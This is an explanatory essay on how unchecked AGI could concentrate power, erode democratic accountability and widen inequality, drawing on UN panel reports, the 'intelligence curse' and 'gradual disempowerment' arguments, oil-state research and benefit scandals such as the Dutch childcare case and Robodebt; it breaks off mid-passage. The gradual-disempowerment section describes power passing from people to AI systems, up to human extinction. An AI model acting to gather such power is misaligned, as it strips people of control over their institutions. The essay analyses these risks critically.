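# How Unchecked AGI Could Undermine Institutions and Widen Global Inequality

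## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. If a few people, companies or governments had AGI and nobody outside could check them, income and power might flow to them, and rulers might no longer need to answer to their citizens. Inequality could then grow within and between countries. This worry about ownership is separate from worries about accidents, weapons and loss of control, which make up much of the debate about AGI.

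An expert panel put this claim before the United Nations in May 2025. The panel worked for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, whose members are the Assembly's former presidents. They support the sitting president but do not speak for the UN, a difference that some of the press missed: NDTV, in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, attributed the warning to the United Nations itself. Jerome Glenn, who runs a futures-research organisation called the Millennium Project, chaired the panel. The other eight members were

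- the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell;
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance;
- Joon Ho Kwak, a technical adviser to South Korea's AI safety institute;
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now invests in AI safety;
- Mariana Todorova, a former member of Bulgaria's parliament;
- Renan Araujo of Brazil and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica, who both work on international AI governance.

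The panel listed six outcomes that it wanted governments to prevent. David Wood reprinted the English text in *Governance of the transition to AGI* on the blog dw2 (2025). The fourth concerns concentrated power. The panel wrote that uncontrolled AGI could widen gaps in wealth and power "on an unprecedented scale". If a few nations, companies or elite groups kept AGI to themselves, they could gain monopolies over intelligence, innovation and industrial production. The panel thought that mass unemployment, loss of privacy and a "collapse of trust in institutions, scientific knowledge, and governance" could follow. AI-generated propaganda could weaken democracies, and new disputes over liability or sovereignty could overwhelm the courts.

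That passage holds several claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a monopoly need not cause unemployment, and people sometimes distrust an accountable government or trust an unaccountable one. The panel did not argue for the links between the claims, and the passage contains no citations or probabilities. Its tone also reflects the panel's terms of reference, which required members to concentrate on AGI rather than today's narrower systems and to stress urgency. These terms appear in the report's Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025). None of the members' biographies describes an economist, although much of the claim is economic. The warning is good evidence that well-informed people have this worry, but rather weak evidence that they are right. The working paper *The political-economic risks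 of AI* treats a very similar outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very damaging. Its author thinks a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom is also possible.

### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly has since created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through Resolution 79/325 of 2025. Its role is to assess existing research each year without prescribing policy. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Members serve in a personal capacity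 until February 2029. Bengio, who had sat on the 2025 panel, co-chairs this one with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. They released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

In that preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Authoritarian capture means, roughly, that rulers or their allies take control of something powerful and use it to escape the limits on them. The panel measured the concentration fairly well. Private organisations produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and at several steps in the supply chain for advanced chips, a single company has 80% or more of the world market. The step from concentration to capture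 is an inference, and the panel worded it as one. The panel could not examine military uses of AI because its mandate excludes them. Members broadly agreed on the text, though none had to endorse every point, and the report includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's views.

The scientific panel pays little attention to AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council of Presidents, Glenn (2026) relayed Bengio's complaint that the panel has no working group on it. According to Bengio, the members worry far more about current harms, concentrated power, inequality and human rights, and both academics and industry-affiliated members resist material they consider hypothetical. The two groups disagree about how much weight to give AGI, but both name concentrated power as a danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at the July launch that governments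 and the public would lose influence over where AI leads if it kept advancing before countries had agreed on common rules (UN News, 2026).

### Two ways to define AGI

Experts have not agreed on what should count as AGI, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes. One approach, used in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), is to test whether an AI has the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test has ten equally weighted components, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on mental tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% but was severely weak at storing long-term memories.

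The other approach defines AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *AGI*, METR traces a similar idea to 1997, when a writer on international security defined AGI partly by its usefulness in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

A definition of AGI in terms of work suits the claim about institutions and inequality better than one in terms of abilities, because the arguments about citizens losing their bargaining power depend on what AI can do in place of people, and at what price. A system could pass every ability test but cost more to run than an office clerk, so employers would keep the clerk. A system that failed the memory test could still do most paid office work, which would affect wages. "Nearly all cognitive work" is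 a demanding version of the work-based definition. It leaves out physical jobs such as roofing, unless AGI also controls capable robots.

The looser the definition of AGI, the sooner a system will meet it and the less significant that will be. The Council's terms of reference stated that AGI did not yet exist. By May 2026, Glenn was describing an "early AGI" that equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and he said some people think it is already here. If they are right, early AGI has arrived without mass unemployment or the collapse of democratic government.

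### Institutions and accountability

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and organisations. For example, a court's judges retire and its building may move, but the losing side in a case still has to obey the judgment, even if that side is the government. Legislatures, tax offices and the press are also institutions.

Accountability is the duty of powerful people to give information, justify their decisions and face consequences. Suppose a ministry stops a disabled person's benefit. It gives information by disclosing how it reached the decision, and justifies the decision by defending it before a tribunal. If the defence fails, the consequence may be an order to restore the payments, or a minister's resignation. All three parts have to work, so a ministry that publishes every decision but ignores the tribunal is transparent but not accountable.

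State capacity is a government's practical ability to raise revenue, deliver services and enforce the law. It is distinct from accountability, since a dictatorship can collect taxes very efficiently and answer to nobody. This is one reason to be careful with the idea that AI will "strengthen" institutions, because better software could raise a state's capacity while leaving its accountability unchanged or lowering it.

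"Unchecked" AGI is AGI that people develop and use without outside bodies that can inspect it, demand reasons and impose consequences. Today's frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) are partly checked, because outsiders get some information about them but have limited means of acting on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some laws do require disclosures.

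Sustainable Development Goal 16 sets a general standard for institutions. It is one of 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. It calls for peaceful and inclusive societies, access to justice for all, and effective, accountable and inclusive institutions at every level. The goal has targets and indicators but is not legally binding.

### Inequality, labour share and rent

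Within-country inequality is the difference in income or wealth among people in the same country. Between-country inequality is the difference in average income among countries. For example, if nine people in country A earn $10,000 a year and the tenth earns $110,000, while all ten people in country B earn $20,000, both countries have an average income of $20,000. There is then no inequality between the countries, but there is a great deal within A.

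If AGI raises the rich person's income in A to $310,000 and nothing else changes, A's average income doubles to $40,000 and the gap between the two countries' averages widens. Nine of A's ten residents have gained nothing. Because most comparisons between countries rely on national averages, this would look like a success for A.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, rather than going to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. If a firm replaces staff costing $6 million with an AI service costing $2 million, and its prices and output stay the same, the $4 million it saves becomes profit. The AI supplier receives the other $2 million and may spend only a little of it on wages, so less of the income goes to workers. Wages don't have to fall when the labour share does, because workers can receive a smaller part of a much larger total. Whether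 AGI would increase total income fast enough to keep wages from falling is one of the main disputes among economists.

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use, usually earned because rivals cannot supply the same asset. If a cloud company would lease out an AI chip for $2 an hour, which covers its costs and an ordinary return, but charges $5 because nobody else has chips to offer, the extra $3 is rent. That rent shrinks if competitors build their own data centres, so it matters how many firms can supply compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that high market concentration can let AI firms charge significant rents. A rentier state is one whose government draws most of its revenue from rents, such as those from oil, and so has less need to tax its people.

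### Where AI stood in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that conversational AI had more than a billion weekly users by mid-2026, and that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earlier than many experts had predicted.

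On RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum estimate of current ability, because AI has improved since researchers published them. The panel's July list of remaining weaknesses included reliability, factual accuracy, work in many of the world's languages, and complex projects with many steps. If AGI means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, it would have to be good at all of these.

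Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ, partly because definitions of AGI differ. All the members of the 2025 panel thought that developers might build AGI within the decade, according to the UNCPGA report, which acknowledges disagreement about the date. In the slides of May 2026, Glenn noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved his estimate for AGI from 2030 to 2028. Glenn thought that "mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code and improve itself, was possible in two to five years. Altman sells AI and Glenn campaigns for rules on AGI, so neither is a neutral forecaster. The scientific panel places self-improving agents in the long term and gives no year. The date matters for institutions because a legislature could rebuild a tax system that depends on wages in fifteen years, but probably not in two.

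Predictions of the economic effects vary just as widely. Cautious estimates collected by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while others put national output 5–7% higher over the same period. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, in which most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology.

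### Three kinds of evidence

Measurements of present AI are the firmest evidence, but they concern systems that fall short of AGI, and the results differ by country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites American data showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the technology's effects, although the American figure covers only young workers.

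Historical analogies show how people and governments behaved when income or power shifted in the past, but they are weaker evidence where AGI differs from those earlier cases. In 2018 about 60% of employment in the United States was in jobs that had not existed in 1940, and economists often cite such figures as a reason to expect new work to replace the old. But people got those jobs because machines could not do them. AGI could, by definition, do most new cognitive jobs too, so new jobs may not replace the work people lose.

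Models of AGI avoid that problem by assuming that AGI exists and working out the consequences. In one full-automation scenario that the panel describes, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The labour share drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The result depends on how easily machines can replace people in the model, and the panel notes that changing this assumption can alter such forecasts substantially. The scenario shows that a country could become far richer while most of its workers became poorer. How likely that is depends on assumptions that data from present AI can test only in part.

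## Why would rulers answer to citizens whose work they no longer need?

If AGI did make a country richer and most of its workers poorer, what those workers could do about it would depend on how far their government still had to listen to them. Several writers think that governments listen largely because they need people, and that AGI would end the need. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
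2. This dependence gives people bargaining power. They can strike, dodge taxes, desert or leave the country, so rulers offer them schools, courts, welfare and the vote.
3. AGI does the work instead, and governments collect their revenue from AI companies and other owners of capital.
4. Rulers now lose little when people withdraw their cooperation, so the threat to withdraw it carries less weight.
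5. Rulers have less reason to invest in people or to listen to them, and over time they do less of both.

Few people would dispute step 1. People disagree mostly about whether governments became responsive because they depended on their citizens' work, and whether they would stop responding without that dependence. Studying present-day AI can't answer either question, because no government has yet stopped needing its workers. The evidence comes from history, especially from countries with oil.

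### Two versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that states, companies and other powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' incomes gains from building schools and roads and running honest courts. Silicon Valley technology companies gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because engineers were scarce and could work elsewhere. If AGI can replace both the taxpayer and the engineer, governments and companies no longer have a financial reason to treat them well.

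The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and govern badly. Drago coined the name in an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, for an effect that Laine had described. Laine argued that AI that replaces labour would reduce society's incentives to care about people and would entrench whoever already held power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with human interests through explicit and implicit influence. They exert explicit influence by, for example, voting or choosing what to buy. They have implicit influence because these systems can't run without human work and thought, and so have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. People rarely notice this implicit influence because no society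 has ever been without it. A tax office relies on most people paying without being forced, and a law takes effect only through officials who can use their judgement or refuse. As AI takes over such roles, both kinds of influence weaken.

This can happen without anyone planning it, as ministries automate because software is cheaper and faster than clerks, and countries automate because their rivals have. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but lose their say over the direction of the economy and the state. In the severe one, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. They think the severe outcome could end in human extinction.

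The two accounts differ most over who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine expect it to stay, at least for a while, with the people who own or govern AI. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems, so presidents and chief executives would lose control along with everyone else. Culture is also a large part of their argument, though Drago and Laine mostly leave it out.

Their remedies differ too. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful, alongside more democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They even see a danger in the obvious remedy of having the state tax AI and share out the proceeds. The tax could pay for a generous welfare state, but the government would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers, and they would depend on it for their living. This is a real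 difficulty for *Position* (2026), which uses the same argument to urge governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to help anyone.

In *The political-economic risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes a view closer to Drago and Laine's. He thinks that financial capital, skilled people and ordinary labour have always needed one another, and that AGI with capable robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income.

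### What a strike could still cost

A strike gives a rough measure of the bargaining power that comes from work. Suppose employers pay workers what the last hour of work adds to output. The labour share then also shows how sensitive output is to labour: if the share is 60%, losing 1% of the workforce reduces output by about 0.6%. For larger losses, a first approximation is

fall in output ≈ labour share × fall in labour.

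Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. If half the workforce went on strike, output would fall at first by about 50% × 60%, or 30%. No government could ignore that for long. If AGI had reduced the labour share to 5%, the same strike would reduce output by 50% × 5%, or 2.5%, more like a mild recession.

The calculation assumes that the strikers are average workers, that the stock of machines is fixed, and that nobody replaces the people who leave. It also assumes that each departure reduces output by the same amount, although each further departure usually reduces it by more. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for output that allows for this, gives falls of about 34% and 3.4% instead. Wages may also differ from what workers add to output, for example because a strong union has raised them or a dominant employer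 has held them down.

The biggest weakness is that it ignores bottlenecks. If the remaining 5% included a few thousand technicians without whom the power grid would fail, those technicians could do far more damage than their pay suggests. They would have a lot of bargaining power, but the general public wouldn't share it, and employers would have a strong reason to automate the technicians' jobs next.

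If output had grown tenfold in the meantime, 2.5% of it would equal a quarter of the old economy's output, so the strike would destroy almost as much as before. But rulers could sit out the strike much more easily because they would still have the other 97.5%.

### Why did elites share power in the first place?

The strike example shows that people could lose one kind of leverage. That loss matters for democracy only if the leverage helped create democracy or helps sustain it.

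There is a long tradition of thinking that rulers answered to citizens because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for taxes and military service. They add that governments needed educated workers, and that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. Drago and Laine give the older example of the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, after which power spread and economic inequality fell.

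In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a more exact account of why European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In the nineteenth century the rich faced riots, strikes and sometimes the prospect of revolution. They could have calmed the poor with a temporary concession, such as poor relief. But the poor could organise a serious revolt only occasionally, and once the danger had passed the rich could take the concession back. The poor knew this, so a promise did not satisfy them. The vote was more credible because it let them influence taxes and spending in later years, when nobody was rioting.

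Carvalho applies this to AGI. If a strike no longer halts production and AI helps the authorities suppress dissent, elites have less to fear and lose one of their reasons for supporting democracy. The inference is fair, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's account the vote was worth having precisely because it lasted after the threat of revolution had gone, and many democracies have since survived for decades without that threat. Its loss therefore need not lead quickly to the loss of the vote, though it would make an attempt to take the vote away less risky.

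Other economists argue that one faction of the elite extended the vote because it expected to gain an advantage over its rivals. If these economists are right, votes stay valuable as long as powerful people are divided and want allies, whatever work the voters do. AGI would then threaten democracy mainly by leaving a single faction in charge.

The link between taxes and representation is also uncertain. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, reviewed findings by specialists on the Middle East. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy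 taxes had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to calls for democracy.

### What oil did to governments

Oil states are the closest existing case of governments that can fund themselves without much help from their people. Ross made one of the first careful statistical tests of whether this makes them less democratic. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, measured reliance on oil as fuel exports' share of GDP, and controlled for other possible causes, such as income and the influence of Islam. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. The same was true for exports of other minerals, but not for exports of farm products.

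Ross examined three possible reasons why oil wealth hinders democracy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people make fewer demands (the "rentier effect"). They can also spend more on police and soldiers (the "repression effect"). And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that tend to produce democracy (the "modernization effect"). All three have a counterpart in a country that depends on AGI for its income.

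In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that comparing countries with one another could not show whether relying on natural resources makes them authoritarian. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and a statistical model can't include all of them. Causation may even run the other way, because a bad government that ruins every other industry will end up relying on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that went back to 1800 for some variables. When countries came to rely more on resources, they did not become more authoritarian. Many of the tests even pointed to a "resource blessing".

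Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. They noted that most years in the data contain little information, because no country produced oil before 1860. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person per year, compared with 49 in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

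Haber and Menaldo also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources, and concluded that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 of them, since most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that this test had no comparison group. Countries without oil had also become more democratic, by a much larger margin.

They attribute the change around 1980 to governments having only recently gained control of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies kept most of the rents from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, just as prices rose sharply.

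This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, though one of the people giving it also made the original claim, and the debate continued. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried further measures of democracy and several statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew into major economies partly on resource revenues and stayed democratic throughout.

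There is fairly good, though disputed, evidence that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. It gives much weaker support to the fear that AGI would turn democracies into autocracies. The studies that find this effect mostly test whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, not whether it ends democracy in countries that already have free elections, independent courts and a critical press.

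### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of such a country. In 1995 its fuel exports came to about 13% of GDP, which put it between Syria and Iran in Ross's ranking of states that relied on oil. It remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a public fund that, according to Drago and Laine, is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who stresses that when oil was found, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an effective civil service, little corruption and an active press. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

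In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is reasonable and applies to any argument from a single success. Norway also never stopped needing its workers. Oil brings in about 30% of its government's revenue, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, schools and companies and pay tax on their wages. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a large income from rents, but not whether they would survive if nearly all income came from rents.

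The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make a better-controlled comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades took power. Both later received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource rents. Oman built public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think the countries diverged because rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt built a welfare state to prevent one.

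*Position* wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Rentier states vary widely in how well they treat their people. Oman's subjects became healthier without gaining much control over their government, so step 5 of the argument may not follow from step 4. People could lose their power and still live well. Oman also shows that bargaining power need not come from work. The sultan didn't need Omanis to pump much of the oil, but he did need them not to rebel. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would protect people from an autocrat with AGI, because AI surveillance and armed drones might make rebellion hopeless.

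### How much is AGI like oil?

Ross argued that minerals, unlike crops, tend to create rentier states because minerals earn rents, the state captures most of those rents, and extraction employs few people. AGI would employ few people almost by definition. Whether it earned rents, and whether the state captured most of them, would depend on the market and the law.

If many firms could supply AGI, there would be little rent for anyone to live on. Carvalho thinks that democratic institutions could break even then, because labour would have lost its value whoever sold the AI. But a government would still need revenue, and if millions of people owned a share of the AI, it would have to tax them. Drago and Laine hope for roughly this when they call for AI to spread widely.

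If a few firms kept the rents from AGI, the better comparison would be the oil industry before the 1970s, when companies held the money and oil had no clear effect on democracy. But those companies were mostly foreign, and governments still had to deal with populations that farmed, traded and paid taxes. With AGI, a government might rely on a few domestic companies for most of its income, and would then have good reason to listen to them before its voters. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. It was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022, and they would expect it to climb towards the share that oil supplies in Norway or even Saudi Arabia, where it is about 75%.

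AGI could be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and has given women somewhat more freedom in the process. A government with oil also still needs human officials, engineers and soldiers. AGI could replace the officials and engineers and, with suitable machines, the soldiers.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that votes and court orders do not depend on anyone's productivity. An unemployed person's ballot counts as much as a surgeon's, and a politician who wants to win has to please both, whatever they pay in tax. Drago and Laine accept that people can matter through their votes as well as their money. But they argue that the vote is itself protected by the threat of strikes, mutinies and uncooperative officials if a ruler cancels an election, and that AGI could remove this threat. Kulveit and colleagues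 add that elections might continue but decide less, as governments came to rely on AI systems that voters and even politicians could not understand.

If this reply is right, an elected government would still have a reason to listen to people who had lost their economic value, because its members would want to be re-elected. That reason would disappear only if somebody could rig, cancel or bypass the election and get away with it. People's economic weakness makes that easier, but laws on who controls the police, the army and the government's AI could prevent it.

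Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet governments in rich democracies are usually very wary of cutting their pensions. This is strong evidence against the idea that governments care only about people who make them money. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a population as a whole needs some bargaining power, because pensioners have children who work, younger voters expect to grow old themselves, and many people see pensions as earned. If hardly anyone worked, there would be no productive majority with a stake in protecting the rest, and no country has yet tested whether voting can protect a dependent majority the way it protects pensioners.

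Rulers may also care whether people accept their right to rule. Even dictators usually prefer to be admired, and some have sincere religious or national commitments. AGI could also make generosity easier to afford: if output rose tenfold, a comfortable income for everyone might take only a small part of it. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would reduce the harm, but they point out that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit, and that geopolitical tensions have risen in the richest period in history. They also think a regime that bought off its people under threat could return to repression once the threat had passed. Their reply is convincing about security but less so about living standards. People without power might live quite well under a kind ruler, but they would have no remedy if his successor treated them badly.

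Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that might correct it, such as protest movements and political conflict. A widespread belief that AGI is coming could also cause upheaval before it arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that governments and firms which held back would lose out to those that did not. These are reasons resistance might fail, but neither paper shows whether it would.

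The strike example suggests that workers have the most leverage before AGI replaces them. While the labour share is near 60%, they can still inflict enormous economic losses on a government that ignores them, but the danger is also easiest to dismiss at this stage.

Another reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought the economic effects it describes were too slow and weak to be the main concern, and that people were more likely to lose their influence through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. The series' defenders answered that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role. Both views could be true, since a slow loss of leverage might do no visible harm until someone exploited it.

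Finally, institutions built beforehand may last, as they did in Norway. Drago and Laine think that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but they doubt that institutions would be stable on their own. Reformers would have to strengthen them while the incentives to support them were already weakening. States also compete, and if countries that neglected their people could outdo those that looked after them, the others might have to neglect theirs too. However, democratic governments have kept up expensive commitments to people who could not pay them back, and Norway resisted strong temptations to spend its oil money badly. But Norway's institutions had about 60 years to settle before the oil came, and countries that begin to prepare for AGI now may have far less time.

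## What happens to accountability when AI makes public decisions?

People who have lost their bargaining power might still be able to rely on the law. A benefit claimant already has little economic leverage, but she can demand reasons from the agency that refused her claim and challenge the decision at a tribunal. That works only if someone at the agency knows why it refused her and someone can face consequences for a wrongful refusal. AI could weaken both conditions long before anyone builds AGI.

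### One claim, decided twice

Suppose Maria, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine, applies for a disability benefit. She fills in a form about how far she can walk, and her doctor writes a letter. The agency refuses her claim, and she appeals. The table compares how two offices would handle her case, one where an official decides and one where an AI model recommends a decision and a caseworker approves it.

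| Step | An official decides | AI recommends, a caseworker approves |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The agency holds the form and the letter. A clerk can explain what is missing, and may face discipline for losing it. | The agency holds the papers, but the supplier may hold the record of how the model processed them. If the model misreads the letter, perhaps nobody notices. |
| Decision | The official knows which facts counted against Maria and can explain them. She risks a warning for carelessness and prosecution for taking a bribe. | The caseworker sees a recommendation, perhaps with a generated explanation that differs from what really produced it. The agency can discipline the caseworker but not the model. |
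| Internal review | A second official rereads the file and can ask the first what she meant. | The reviewer may run the same model again and get the same mistake. |
| Tribunal | The judges can question the official and order payment. | The judges can order payment, but the caseworker can't answer for the model and the supplier may refuse to disclose how it works. |
| Afterwards | A manager can retrain or dismiss the official. | The agency can complain to the supplier, whose contract may limit what it owes. |

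The middle column makes real offices look better than they are. Overworked officials send form letters, forget their reasons or think of better ones later, and agencies seldom dismiss anyone over one wrong refusal. AI also has an advantage over a human official, because an investigator can rerun Maria's case with only one fact changed, such as her nationality, and see whether the result changes. But the investigator needs access to the model, and the agency must have kept the version that refused Maria.

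A model can also spread a mistake more widely than an official can. An official who misunderstands the rule on walking distance might wrongly refuse a few dozen people before a colleague notices, while a model with the same flaw repeats it in every office at once. If the model handles a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, that is 20,000 people. If one in twenty appeals and they all win, the tribunal corrects 1,000 cases and the other 19,000 refusals stand. The judges see the appeals one at a time, so they may never realise that the cases have a common cause.

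### How responsibility gets lost

The British writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that cuts people off from anyone who could change a decision or answer for it. This can happen without a computer, as when a call-centre worker can only repeat company policy. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Hartzog and Silbey discuss a related problem, the "ethics sink", in which an AI system obscures which person was responsible. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who coined that term, think careful design can prevent it. Hartzog and Silbey doubt this because they expect people under pressure to save money or finish quickly to take shortcuts.

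Agencies usually reply that a human makes the final decision. How much this helps depends on whether the human really checks. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, volunteers with an imperfect automated aid missed problems when the aid failed to flag them, while volunteers without an aid caught them. Workload makes this worse. A caseworker who has to review 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over two minutes for each. She also has a reason to agree with the system, since she can blame it if its recommendation turns out to be wrong but is responsible herself if she wrongly overrules it.

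Private suppliers can also make public decisions harder to examine. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a computer-generated risk score. The company behind the score treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how it had weighed his record. The court let the sentence stand, though it told judges to treat such scores with caution. A government that depends on a supplier has less power to insist on disclosure, especially once the staff who used to do the work have left. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) point out in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that if many agencies build on the same model, one flaw can cause harm in all of them, while each agency's overseers see only their own part.

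### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two benefit scandals show how this can go wrong. Neither involved advanced AI.

From about 2005 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some families lost their homes. The administration paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, it reclaimed the whole benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could document only €900 of her own €1,000 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000.

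From 2013, officials used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and checked those with high scores by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who did the checks got no explanation for the high scores. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the administration €2.75 million.

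An AI model selected Dutch parents for checks, and officials then demanded money from them under a harsh reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax administration. The authorities have since recognised well over 30,000 victims. Hartzog and Silbey write in a footnote to an early draft that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents, which is roughly the right number but puts too much of the blame on the software.

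The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used even simpler technology. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and legitimately claim benefits for the other half, when she had no income. Her annual income would be A$26,000, so the system would record A$1,000 for each fortnight she was on benefits and calculate a debt. She would then have to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

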